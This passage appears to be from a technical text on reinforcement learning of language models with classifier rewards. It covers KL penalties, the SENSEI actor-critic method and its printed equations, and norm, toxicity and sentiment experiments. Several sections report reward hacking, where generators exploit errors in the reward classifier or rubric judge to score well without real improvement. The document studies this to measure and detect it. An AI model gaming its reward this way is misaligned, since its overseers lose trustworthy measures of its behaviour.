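This is Bayes' rule. The reference model supplies the prior, the classifier supplies the likelihood of the label "acceptable", and Z is the reference model's overall probability of writing an acceptable text. Korbak and colleagues conclude that training with a KL penalty approximates Bayesian inference. In the ideal case, the generator becomes the reference model conditioned on its text being acceptable. CriticControl aims for the same distribution by steering a frozen generator.

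Suppose the reference model has three ways of completing the Amy prompt, with the invented probabilities below. Of 100 completions, 60 involve staying home, 30 mention a taxi and 10 offer a lift. If the classifier's probabilities are right, people accept 12, 15 and 9 of these, respectively. Offers of a lift make up 9 of the 36 accepted texts, so their probability at the optimum is 0.25.

| Completion | Classifier's p | Reference model | Reward log p, β = 1 | Reward log p, β = 0.5 | Reward p, β = 0.1 |
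|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay home and watch television | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| tell her to call a taxi | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| offer to drive her there | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| *Average p* | – | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| *KL from the reference model* | – | 0 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 2.00 |

Training stops at these values because the penalty makes all completions equally rewarding. At the β = 1 optimum, the offer has a reward of log 0.9 = −0.11, and the penalty subtracts 0.92 because the offer has become 2.5 times as probable. The evening at home has a reward of log 0.2 = −1.61, and the penalty term adds 0.59 because the evening has become less probable. These two completions and the taxi all total −1.02, so every advantage is zero.

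Halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares p, as if two people had judged each text independently and both had to accept it. The classifier has made only one judgement, so a β below 1 counts the same evidence more than once. If the classifier is calibrated and the aim is to filter the reference model, a β of 1 is the natural choice. But Amy still goes without a lift in three out of four of the filtered model's texts, and a developer who wants better average behaviour has to use a lower β than Bayes' rule justifies.

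The effect of a given β also depends on the reward. With β = 1, the probability of the offer would rise from 0.10 to only 0.17 if the reward were p itself, but to 0.67 if the reward were the log-odds. With p as the reward, lowering β to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.94.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why the average reward in earlier experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

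### Hard labels and lost variety

For a hard label, the factor e<sup>R/β</sup> is e<sup>1/β</sup> for accepted texts and 1 for the rest. Accepted texts therefore keep their probabilities relative to one another, and as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with all rejected texts filtered out. Dymetman shows that the β needed for a given acceptance rate depends heavily on the reference model's own acceptance rate. To reach 90%, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model's rate is 10%, and twice that if it is 50%. He suggests choosing a target acceptance rate and calculating β from it.

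With the penalty, the exact optimal generator gives a positive probability to every text that the reference model can write. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the generator cannot collapse. This is only a weak guarantee of variety, because a positive probability can still be negligible and a real network may be unable to represent the optimum.

Dymetman illustrates the second problem with a toy generator that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three. The label accepts the 9 of 27 possible sequences whose first and last tokens match. The generator chooses the third token from the second alone, so it can't reliably repeat the first. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of these. The filtered reference model would give about 49% to the other six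 accepted sequences, which the generator rarely produced.

A generator of the same type could be more varied, but the one that best covered all nine accepted sequences wrote an accepted one only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the reference model. Real language models use the whole preceding text and are far more flexible, so the example shows how collapse can happen but not how often. Dymetman calls his argument a qualitative prediction.

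### Two directions of KL

The KL penalty, KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>), is known as reverse KL. It averages over texts that the generator writes, so it penalises the generator for writing what the reference model would rarely write. Forward KL, KL(π<sub>ref</sub> ‖ π), averages over texts that the reference model writes, so it penalises the generator for no longer writing what the reference model often writes.

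Two modified versions of the reference model in the Amy example illustrate the difference. The first never writes that Amy stays home, but keeps the other outcomes in the same proportions. The second writes gibberish in 10% of its texts, compared with one in a million for the reference model.

| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Never stays home | 0.92 | Infinite |
| Writes gibberish 10% of the time | 1.06 | 0.11 |

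Reverse KL is the better penalty for removing immoral or toxic text. It penalizes the generator moderately for dropping a bad completion altogether and heavily for producing gibberish. A forward KL penalty would force the generator to keep some probability on everything the reference model writes, including insults.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives a different form of optimum for a forward penalty. Each reference probability is multiplied by β/(c − R(y)), where the constant c is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. With p as the reward and β = 0.1, the evening at home would have a probability of 0.08, compared with 0.01 under the reverse penalty.

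Experiments on reasoning tasks give mixed results. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for training a small model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices too random. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), forward KL did much better, but it was measured against a rough distribution derived from the current generator instead of a frozen reference model, and the generator was not meant to copy that distribution closely.

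The derivation above shows that reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ π\*), the divergence of the generator π from the optimum π\*. This makes collapse easier, because the generator loses relatively little by ignoring some of the good texts in π\*. Minimising KL(π\* ‖ π) instead would push the generator to cover them all, but this requires samples from π\*, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes as intractable.

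However, Korbak and colleagues cite an approximation, Generative Distributional Control, which minimises the forward divergence and gets results comparable to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They argue from this that penalised training succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. The comparison is better evidence that distribution matching matters than that reward doesn't, because the reward still determines the target.

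### Other anchors

A developer can also mix ordinary maximum-likelihood training into the objective, as Bahdanau and colleagues did for translation. The extra term is

γ E<sub>x∼D</sub>[log π(x)]

where D is a collection of documents and γ here is the weight of the term, not a discount factor. OpenAI's InstructGPT used documents from pretraining in this way to repair losses on standard language tests, according to Lambert. Maximising this term is the same as minimising the forward KL from the documents to the generator. It protects fluency and general knowledge, but if the documents contain stories in which friends refuse to help, it protects those too.

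Another anchor is the entropy bonus that Mnih and colleagues used to keep probabilities spread out. The KL penalty already contains one, as this identity from *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows:

−KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>) = H(π) + Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y) log π<sub>ref</sub>(y)

H(π) is the entropy, and the second term favours texts to which the reference model assigns high probability. An entropy bonus alone omits the second term, so the optimal π(y) is proportional to e<sup>R(y)/β</sup>, as if the reference model gave every string of tokens the same probability. Nearly all strings of tokens are nonsense, so the bonus encourages variety without protecting fluency.

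Developers can combine an entropy bonus with a KL penalty. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to a stronger KL penalty towards a flattened version of the reference model. If the two terms have equal weights, flattening means taking the square root of each reference probability and rescaling, so 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The generator then produces the rare offer of a lift more often, but also rare nonsense.

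With early stopping, the developer adds no extra term but tracks the KL divergence and ends training when it reaches a limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at the same KL divergence, an explicit penalty gives a higher score on the learned reward than early stopping but no improvement by the true standard. If that holds generally, the penalty's main practical advantage is that training settles at a stable point, so the developer doesn't have to choose when to stop.

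Reinforcement learning tends somewhat to keep the generator close to its starting point even without an explicit constraint, because it learns from texts that the generator already writes. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which reinforcement learning changed the original model less than supervised fine-tuning did and caused less forgetting of earlier abilities. Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, with an R² of 0.96. This is good evidence that KL divergence is a useful measure of lost abilities, but it doesn't show whether the new text is better.

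### Distance is not harm

The KL penalty does not depend on whether a change makes the generator kinder or crueller. Suppose the reference model produces a harmful completion 1% of the time and the classifier wrongly labels it as good. Raising its probability to 5%, while keeping the other completions in the same proportions, gives a KL divergence of only 0.04. That is less than a quarter of the 0.17 for the Bayesian optimum in the Amy example, but the generator now produces the harmful completion five times as often.

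Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes the problem explicit by splitting the reward into true acceptability q and a spurious feature s that the reward model also favours:

R = αq + (1 − α)s

Here α, which is between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward aligns with acceptability. Dividing R by a small β magnifies both parts of R, which pushes the generator harder towards the spurious feature as well as towards acceptable text. Gans recommends a larger penalty when the reward is in doubt.

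With log p as the reward and β = 1, a text can become at most 1/Z times as probable as it was, because p cannot exceed 1. In the Amy example this limit is 2.8, so a harmful text that the reference model writes once in a thousand completions would appear at most about three times in a thousand, however badly the classifier overrates it. At β = 0.5 the limit is 5.6. With p as the reward and β = 0.1, an overrated text could become more than 20 times as probable.

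## SENSEI: an actor-critic method for moral and non-toxic text

SENSEI, which Liu and colleagues published in 2022, combines the classifier reward, critic and KL penalty described so far. They tested it on moral, dutiful and non-toxic writing, and the classifiers accepted more than 90% of the trained generators' texts on each task. Human raters saw a much smaller improvement, and on two of the three tasks they rated the output of a far simpler method almost as highly.

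### Three datasets and three classifiers

Each training example is a context followed by a response, labeled 1 if the response fits the value and 0 if it doesn't. Moral Stories supplies 20,000 examples, half of them moral. In these, the context contains the norm, the situation and the character's goal, and the response contains an action and its consequence. The deontology part of ETHICS supplies 25,356 examples, 54% of them reasonable.

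Liu and colleagues took 10,000 examples from RealToxicityPrompts. An example is good if its prompt and continuation both score below 0.5 for toxicity, and bad if both score above 0.5.

They then trained one RoBERTa-large classifier per dataset. The F1 scores were 95.3 for Moral Stories, 83.2 for deontology and 88.5 for toxicity. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted texts that are actually acceptable, with recall, the share of acceptable texts that the classifier accepts.

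The classifier can learn a shortcut from two of these datasets. In the toxicity data, a polite prompt always comes with a polite continuation, so the classifier can often guess the label from the prompt alone. It is never trained on an insult that follows a polite prompt, but it has to detect such insults when it scores a generator. In Moral Stories, the crowd workers tended to give moral actions happy endings, and the response includes the ending. A generator might therefore earn reward by writing that everything turned out well. The paper reports no test for either shortcut, and a high F1 score on data with the same patterns would not reveal them.

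### One network for actor and critic

The generator is GPT-2 medium, which has 340 million parameters. It first learns from the dataset by maximum likelihood. The critic uses a small extra layer to turn the 1,024 numbers in GPT-2's internal state at each token into a single forecast. The reference model is a frozen GPT-2 medium.

The training loop then repeats these steps:

1. The generator writes responses to contexts from the dataset.
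2. The classifier scores each response, and the program deducts a KL penalty from the score.
3. Generalised advantage estimation, with λ = 0.95 and γ = 1, combines the reward with the critic's forecasts to give each token a return.
4. A single update reduces the sum of the critic's loss and the actor's loss.

The actor and critic share GPT-2's parameters, so both losses change the whole network. The method adds the two losses with equal weight. Training on four graphics cards took 76 minutes for Moral Stories, 55 for deontology and 27 for toxicity. It stopped once the classifier's reward had not risen for three passes through the data.

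Liu and colleagues call SENSEI "offline" because people label the data once, before training, and nobody has to rate new text as the generator changes. In reinforcement learning, the word usually means that the system learns from a fixed record of past actions without trying new ones. SENSEI is not offline in that sense, because its generator writes new text in every round.

### The equations as printed

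Several formulas in the paper differ from the standard ones. Some of the differences are probably slips in the notation, but they would matter to anyone who built the method from the paper. The reward is

r = σ(log f(x, y))

where f is the classifier, x the context and y the response. The paper describes log f as a log-likelihood, so f should be the probability p that the response fits the value. But then

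σ(log p) = 1/(1 + 1/p) = p/(1 + p)

which is 0.33 at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.9 and never more than 0.5. Liu and colleagues describe the result as the likelihood that people would classify the text as aligned, and a perfect text should then get 1. The sigmoid gives p back only when its input is the log-odds, which is probably what they meant. The literal version ranks texts in the same order, but it squeezes the rewards into half the range. The KL penalty has a fixed weight of 1, so it would count for more.

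The formula for the return is

Q<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>l≥1</sub> (λγ)<sup>l</sup> [r<sub>t</sub> + γV(s<sub>t+l+1</sub>)]

Standard generalised advantage estimation starts the sum at l = 0, uses the reward at position t + l, and subtracts the critic's current forecast, V(s<sub>t+l</sub>), from each term. Of these three differences, the missing subtraction has the largest effect. The table compares the earlier completion "definitely help her", with forecasts of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.90 and a final score of 0.92, with an invented bad one, "definitely stay home", with forecasts of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.15 and a final score of 0.10. It uses the standard formula with λ = 0.95 and changes only the subtraction.

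| Token | With subtraction | Without subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| definitely (help her) | 0.401 | 2.235 |
| help | 0.369 | 1.774 |
| her | 0.020 | 0.920 |
| definitely (stay home) | −0.375 | 0.783 |
| stay | −0.448 | 0.245 |
| home | −0.050 | 0.100 |

Without the subtraction, every token of the bad completion gets a positive weight. Training could still move in the right direction, as REINFORCE does without a baseline, but the critic would no longer reduce the noise. Each additional token also adds another positive forecast, so longer texts would tend to score higher.

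The KL term uses the forward direction, from the reference model to the generator, KL(π<sub>ref</sub> ‖ π). As the previous section showed, this penalises gibberish only lightly and discourages the generator from dropping refusals to help.

The way the penalty enters the reward creates a subtler problem. The divergence at a given position depends on the text so far, but not on which token the generator picks next, so it acts like a baseline for that choice and its effect averages out. The penalty can only discourage earlier tokens that lead to positions where the two models disagree, whereas the usual log-ratio penalty pulls each choice back towards the reference model.

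The actor's loss is

L = −[π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) / π<sub>ref</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)] Q<sub>t</sub> + 0.1 log π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)

Unlike the ratio in PPO, this one compares the generator with the frozen reference model and is not clipped. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the ratio is 5 and further updates for that token are five times as large. This speeds up drift from the reference model when a developer would want to slow it down. The last term is meant as an entropy bonus, but the average slope of log π is zero for tokens sampled from the current generator. As printed, the term therefore adds noise without steadily pushing the generator towards variety.

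The classifier's scores rose a great deal, so something in the program worked. The program may well have used the standard formulas, but the paper does not show which version produced the results.

### What the classifier measured

The main measure is alignment accuracy, the percentage of generated responses that the classifier accepts. Likelihood training teaches the model to imitate the whole dataset, good and bad, while data filtering uses only the approved half. The DialoGPT method generates several candidates and picks one using a scoring model separate from the reward classifier. The perplexity figures come from GPT-2 XL, and the SENSEI figures are averages over five runs.

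| Method | Moral Stories | Deontology | Toxicity | Perplexity, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 55.8 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 11.4 / 15.6 / 22.5 |
| Data filtering | 60.4 | 70.4 | 79.2 | 12.5 / 17.3 / 23.1 |
| DialoGPT reranking | 75.3 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 23.6 / 20.5 / 30.8 |
| SENSEI without critic learning | 87.4 | 79.8 | 85.7 | 10.5 / 19.0 / 30.3 |
| SENSEI | 93.5 | 93.1 | 90.3 | 11.7 / 16.3 / 27.6 |
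| GPT-3, likelihood training | 82.6 | 85.7 | 87.8 | 9.4 / 12.3 / 15.8 |

SENSEI has the highest accuracy on every task, but it also raises perplexity. The increase is slight on the first two tasks and larger on toxicity, where perplexity rises from 22.5 to 27.6.

The paper gives too little attention to the GPT-3 model in the last row. This model had 1.3 billion parameters, about four times as many as GPT-2 medium, and it only imitated the data, including the immoral examples. It still closed about 70% of the gap between likelihood training and SENSEI on the first two tasks and almost 90% on toxicity. Much of GPT-2's apparent lack of values may therefore have been a small model's difficulty in following the context.

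Removing critic learning made SENSEI's scores worse by 6.1 points on Moral Stories, 13.3 on deontology and 4.6 on toxicity. Both versions were trained to score well on the same classifier, so this comparison is fairer than the others in the table, although the paper doesn't specify what replaced the critic's forecasts in the return. On deontology and toxicity, the full version also did better on perplexity and on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with an approved human response. Neither measure involves the classifier. On Moral Stories, the full version was slightly worse on both, with a ROUGE-L score of 18.5 compared with 19.3 without critic learning.

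SENSEI's ROUGE-L score was 4.6 points higher than data filtering's on deontology, but only 0.2 points higher on Moral Stories and 0.4 on toxicity. The large gains on the last two tasks therefore appear only in the classifier's scores. The small differences in ROUGE-L are weak evidence against SENSEI, because a good response can share few words with the one that a crowd worker happened to write.

The method also needed a lot of data. With a quarter of the Moral Stories training set, SENSEI's accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 40.9% for data filtering and 30.6% for likelihood training. Liu and colleagues used these weaker models to test whether examples in the prompt could mislead the generator. One immoral example lowered accuracy only slightly, by 0.07 points for SENSEI and 1.07 points for the likelihood-trained model.

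### Transfer to other values

Liu and colleagues tested whether a generator trained for one value also does better on another. They used the two remaining tasks and two small datasets: HHH, with 178 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and TruthfulQA, with 299 questions that invite false answers. Each cell lists SENSEI's accuracy first, then that of data filtering.

| Trained on | Moral Stories | Deontology | Toxicity | HHH | TruthfulQA |
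|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | – | 87 / 32 | 66 / 36 | 76 / 55 | 45 / 31 |
| Deontology | 76 / 47 | – | 56 / 41 | 53 / 35 | 55 / 29 |
| Toxicity | 59 / 55 | 60 / 53 | – | 80 / 64 | 53 / 49 |

SENSEI wins all twelve comparisons, which is arguably better evidence for the method than the main results. When a generator trained on Moral Stories is given deontology prompts, its output is presumably scored by the deontology classifier, which was not used to compute its reward. The two classifiers have the same architecture and could make some of the same errors, but they were trained on different labels.

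Transfer is strong between the two moral datasets. Training with SENSEI on one gives better results on the other than likelihood training on that other dataset, with 87% against 69.8% on deontology and 76% against 55.8% on Moral Stories. Transfer to toxicity is weaker. Training on Moral Stories gives 66% there, less than the 70.3% from imitating the toxicity dataset with its toxic half included. The HHH and TruthfulQA results are harder to interpret because the paper describes classifiers only for the three training datasets and doesn't explain how these answers were judged.

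### When the reward classifier is also the judge

Liu and colleagues measured SENSEI's alignment accuracy with the same classifier they had used to reward it in training. They disclose this in their description of the setup but do not list it as a limitation. A response that exploits a classifier error raises the reward in training and then counts as a success in testing. Using new test prompts does not help, because the same error-prone classifier still scores the responses.

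On deontology, the classifier accepted 93.1% of SENSEI's responses. Its F1 score of 83.2 implies that it accepts about 83% of the human-written responses that people approved, if its two error rates are similar. On that assumption, it accepted SENSEI's responses more often than people's own approved answers. This odd result could mean that SENSEI wrote clearer cases than the crowd workers, or that it learned which features raise the classifier's score.

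The comparison with other methods is also lopsided, since none of the baselines used the classifier. It omits an obvious baseline in which the likelihood-trained model writes several responses and the one that the classifier scores highest is kept. If each response to a Moral Stories prompt had a 55.8% chance of passing, at least one of four would pass 96% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because some prompts are harder than others. Still, selection might have come close to 93.5% without reinforcement learning, and including it would have helped show how much of the improvement came from the training method and how much from having the classifier.

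As in SENSEI, Cao and colleagues used Perspective both to reward their generator and to grade it. *Mix and Match* (2022), which steers generation with a classifier, handles the problem better. It reports accuracy on its internal classifier, where a high score is expected, and also on external classifiers that other people trained.

A single classifier can give misleading scores even when nobody has trained a generator against it. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) tested twelve systems that control properties such as sentiment and topic, and averaged the verdicts of three classifiers for each of these properties. Most results were worse than the original papers had reported. Lorandi and Belz also regenerated all the texts under standard conditions and changed the test data, so the choice of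 classifier explains only part of the drop.

A shared judge inflates the results more when it is less accurate. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained generators on medical and science questions, with one language model checking each answer against a rubric. A panel of three stronger models not used in training then graded the same answers. When the weak model GPT-4o-mini gave the reward, its scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39% of the rubric points that the generator had newly earned, and this share grew to 65% over training. With a stronger model giving the reward, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

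Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. Agreement and F1 are different measures, but the figure suggests that SENSEI's deontology classifier was closer to the weak judge than to the strong one.

Switching to a new judge sometimes changes the result less. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run in which Gemini 3 Flash provided both the reward and the grades, and the average score rose by 0.039. When GPT-5.4-mini, an independent judge, graded fresh answers to the same 81 prompts, the rise was 0.023 and could have been due to chance. Because both the answers and the judge had changed, the smaller gain does not prove that the first judge's grades were too generous.

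Training on a judge's rewards also doesn't guarantee the best grade from that judge. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the SENSEI team, trained versions of a small model on medical questions with rewards from different judges, then used GPT-4o-mini to grade the results. On a test of 1,000 prompts, the version trained with GPT-4o-mini's rewards scored 0.296, below the 0.317 of the version trained with DeepSeek-V3.1's. The training and test rubrics were different, and the choice of training judge also affected the length of the answers. The result doesn't show how much lower each score would have been with an outside judge.

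*Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a practical check for this. Every 20 training steps, the researchers grade the generator's answers to unfamiliar prompts with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family, then track the gap between the two scores. A judge that always scores slightly too high adds only a constant to the gap, so the warning sign is a gap that grows during training. SENSEI could have used a second classifier trained on different labels in the same way, which would have been a better basis for deciding when to stop training than the reward itself.

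### What people thought of the text

The main independent check on SENSEI is a study of 210 US participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They rated how strongly they agreed that a text was aligned with the value in question, from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). Each earned a dollar for answering 16 questions and spent about 19 seconds on each question. The last two columns compare SENSEI's lead over data filtering in these ratings with its lead in the classifier's accuracy.

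| Task | Likelihood | Data filtering | DialoGPT | SENSEI | Lead, people | Lead, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | 4.77 | 5.22 | 4.81 | 5.25 | 0.03 | 33.1 points |
| Deontology | 4.57 | 4.85 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 0.06 | 22.7 points |
| Toxicity | 5.23 | 5.25 | 5.45 | 5.61 | 0.36 | 11.1 points |

Human raters scored SENSEI 0.34 to 0.48 points higher than likelihood training across the three tasks, and each difference was statistically significant. These ratings support the method because the raters had no part in the reward.

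Data filtering is the stronger baseline, and the evidence that SENSEI beats it is thin. Filtering just leaves the disapproved half of the data out of training, so it needs no classifier, critic or reinforcement learning. It achieved 94% of SENSEI's gain on Moral Stories and 82% on deontology. Liu and colleagues tested each method only against likelihood training, so they did not test SENSEI against data filtering. SENSEI's leads of 0.03 and 0.06 on a seven-point scale are very small, and nothing suggests that raters could tell the two methods apart on these tasks.

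On toxicity, by contrast, data filtering gained only 0.02 points and SENSEI gained 0.38. SENSEI's 0.36-point lead over data filtering is nearly as large as its statistically significant lead over likelihood training. A direct test would probably have found this lead significant too, if the ratings varied to a similar degree.

The two leads are measured on different scales, so their sizes cannot be compared directly. A small improvement that raters barely notice could move many texts past a classifier's threshold. But this doesn't explain why the lead measured by the classifier is largest on Moral Stories, where raters saw almost no difference, and smallest on toxicity, where they saw the most.

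Exploitation of the classifier can't fully explain its disagreement with the raters either. Neither DialoGPT nor data filtering was trained against the classifier, yet it scored DialoGPT about 15 points higher on both Moral Stories and deontology, while the raters preferred data filtering on both. The classifiers were apparently a poor measure of generated text even without such training, despite an F1 score of 95.3 on Moral Stories. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, warn that accuracy on the data used to build a reward doesn't prevent reinforcement learning from amplifying patterns that the reward wrongly favours.

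Liu and colleagues also assessed how similar each text was to human writing. SENSEI scored lower than likelihood training on every task, by 0.22 points on Moral Stories, 0.08 on deontology and 0.06 on toxicity. None of these differences was significant, and they conclude that the loss in quality is acceptable. The ratings of overall quality support this conclusion, since SENSEI had the highest average on all three tasks. But the p-value for readability on Moral Stories was 0.09, which is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to rule out a real loss.

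Some of the p-values are also hard to reconcile with the averages. On Moral Stories, DialoGPT's lead of 0.04 over likelihood training has a p-value of 0.07, while on deontology a lead four times as large has a p-value of 0.06. Both can be true only if the ratings were much more consistent on one task than on the other, or if the number of ratings differed a lot.

Participants did not rate a version of SENSEI without critic learning. The evidence that the critic helps, which is the main argument for an actor-critic method, therefore comes only from the automatic measures.

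### Stated limits, and a method that learns to edit

Liu and colleagues list mostly practical limits. GPT-2's limited context length restricts how many examples fit in a prompt. All the experiments are in English, and other languages and cultures may need their own labelled data. In their ethics statement, they add that SENSEI can inherit biases from GPT-2. It can also copy outdated norms from the labelled examples and has no way to detect when it does.

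Their next method, Second Thought, instead teaches a language model to turn the disapproved text into text that respects the violated value through a chain of edits. For example, the model might delete "stay home and watch television" and insert "offer to drive her there". It learns the edits mostly through ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of bad and good text, and reinforcement learning then refines them. Because the steps are visible, a person can more easily see why the text changed and correct a bad edit. *Second Thoughts are Best* (2023) reports better results than earlier methods on three value-alignment datasets and successful transfer to new values from a few examples, supported by extensive human evaluation.

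## Experiments on norms, toxicity, sentiment and dialogue rules

SENSEI's classifier scores and human ratings showed different amounts of improvement in the text. Other experiments with classifier rewards allow similar comparisons, though several had no human raters. Most date from 2019 to 2022 and used versions of GPT-2, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. Work from 2025 and 2026 uses newer generators and usually a separate judge. It also has to account for chat models getting a perfect safety score by refusing to answer, which was rarely a problem with GPT-2.

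### Norms in short stories

Peng and colleagues used classifiers of normative behaviour to train the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters). For *Plotto* and the science-fiction summaries, they further trained the Goofus and Gallant classifier on each collection. The classifier transferred poorly to ROCstories, the collection of everyday stories, so they gathered new labels for those stories.

As in the earlier check of the classifiers, each generator had learned to imitate one collection and continued sentences from it. The classifier now gave each continuation a label C, 1 for normative and 0 for non-normative. The loss for a sentence is

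loss = ℓ × [1 + ρβ(1 − C)]

where ℓ is the average cross-entropy per word and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Here β is not the weight of a KL penalty. It equals 1 − 0.05i at iteration i, so the penalty weakens as training goes on.

The printed loss is not a standard policy gradient, although the paper calls the method one. REINFORCE minimises −R(y) log π(y), which gives better text a larger weight. This loss instead gives non-normative sentences a larger weight (1 + ρβ) than normative ones (1). The effect of this weighting depends on which words ℓ treats as correct. The paper calls them the "ground truth" words, which could mean two things when the generator wrote the sentence itself.

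If the correct words are the generator's own, the loss trains it in the wrong direction. In a one-parameter version of the Amy example, suppose the offer of a lift has probability 0.30, the evening at home has probability 0.70, and ρβ = 1. REINFORCE with a hard label gives an average slope of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 in favour of the offer. The printed loss gives 0.30 × 0.70 − 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = −0.21, so the generator would learn to write the evening at home more often. If the correct words instead come from the next sentence in the collection, the method is maximum-likelihood training with larger steps after a bad sentence, and it doesn't directly reward or penalise what the generator wrote.

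The results went in the intended direction, so the program probably didn't follow the first reading. It may have followed the second, which would make the classifier less important than the paper suggests. A control with the same extra training but no classifier would have helped settle this, but the paper compares the trained generator only with the generator before the extra training. The method also has no critic, baseline or KL penalty. Peng and colleagues relied on the word loss to keep sentences coherent, and they trained only one of GPT-2's 12 attention heads to limit overfitting.

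Crowd workers again labelled the generated sentences by majority vote. The table gives the percentage of non-normative sentences before and after.

| Collection | Sentences tested | People, before | People, after | Classifier, before | Classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories (ROCstories) | 50 | 58.5 | 22.6 | 64.2 | 26.4 |
| Plotto | 50 | 72.9 | 53.1 | 81.3 | 59.2 |
| Science fiction | 300 | 26.6 | 18.3 | 35.1 | 15.8 |

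The fall on everyday stories is too large to be chance, but the other two are less certain. Given the sample sizes, the 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 39 points for the 20-point fall on Plotto and about 2 to 15 points for the 8-point fall on science fiction. Perplexity barely changed on any of the three datasets.

On science fiction, the share of sentences flagged by the classifier fell by 19 points, more than twice the fall in the share flagged by crowd workers. The classifier flagged more sentences than the crowd workers before training and fewer afterwards. This could happen if training favoured sentences that the classifier wrongly accepts, although the 2.5-point difference after training could easily be noise. On the other two collections, the classifier still flagged more sentences than the crowd workers after training.

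Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with toxicity and sentiment classifiers. To make improvement easier to see, they first fine-tuned some generators only on toxic comments or only on negative reviews. According to the crowd workers, toxic output then fell from 57.0% to 30.7% and negative output from 76.3% to 42.3%. When they started from a balanced mixture of good and bad text, toxic output fell only from 33.0% to 28.8% and negative output from 36.1% to 29.9%. Both smaller falls could be due to chance, since the samples were 200 and 100 sentences. The large effects therefore come from generators that the researchers had deliberately made worse, and these are easier to improve than ordinary ones.

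### Sentiment as a test reward

Sentiment classifiers are easy to train because reviews come with star ratings. Researchers have often used them in place of a moral reward, but they are a poor substitute. Peng and colleagues labelled 300 sentences from the science-fiction collection and 300 generated ones for both sentiment and morality, and the two labels agreed on only 53% of the sentences. Many sentences described acceptable behaviour in negative words, or bad behaviour in neutral or positive ones.

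Sentiment is more useful for testing the training method. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used it this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that continued passages from books. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log-odds for "positive" as a mock reward. They also simulated a person who always preferred the continuation with the higher mock reward. This let them compare PPO training directly on the mock reward with PPO training on a reward model that had learned only from the simulated choices.

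With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, learning a reward from comparisons worked nearly as well as the first method. But the simulated person was perfectly consistent and followed a rule that a neural network could represent, so real preferences should be harder to learn.

Because the mock reward was known, Ziegler and colleagues could also check how close PPO came to the best possible generator. This optimum gives each text its reference probability times e<sup>R/β</sup> (see the section on the KL penalty). They estimated its average reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting them by this factor. After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO's reward was still well below this estimate at the same KL divergence. More training closed most of the gap. Results from a short PPO run may therefore reflect unfinished training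 as much as the reward.

The main experiments used real labellers and a larger GPT-2, with 774 million parameters. After the generator was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred it to the original model 86% of the time. They also preferred it to a generator trained on review sentiment.

Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022) introduced the software library RL4LMs in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, which includes an experiment on film reviews. GPT-2 continued a review from its beginning, and a sentiment classifier scored the result. They compared PPO with their own variant, NLPO (natural language policy optimisation), which keeps a copy of the generator that is updated only occasionally. At each step the copy ranks the possible next tokens, and the generator can sample only from the most probable ones that together make up a fixed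 share of the copy's probability. Because the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, this removes many that would almost certainly be nonsense.

| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 32 |
| PPO | 0.60 | 34 |
| NLPO | 0.61 | 34 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.84 | 42 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.86 | 42 |

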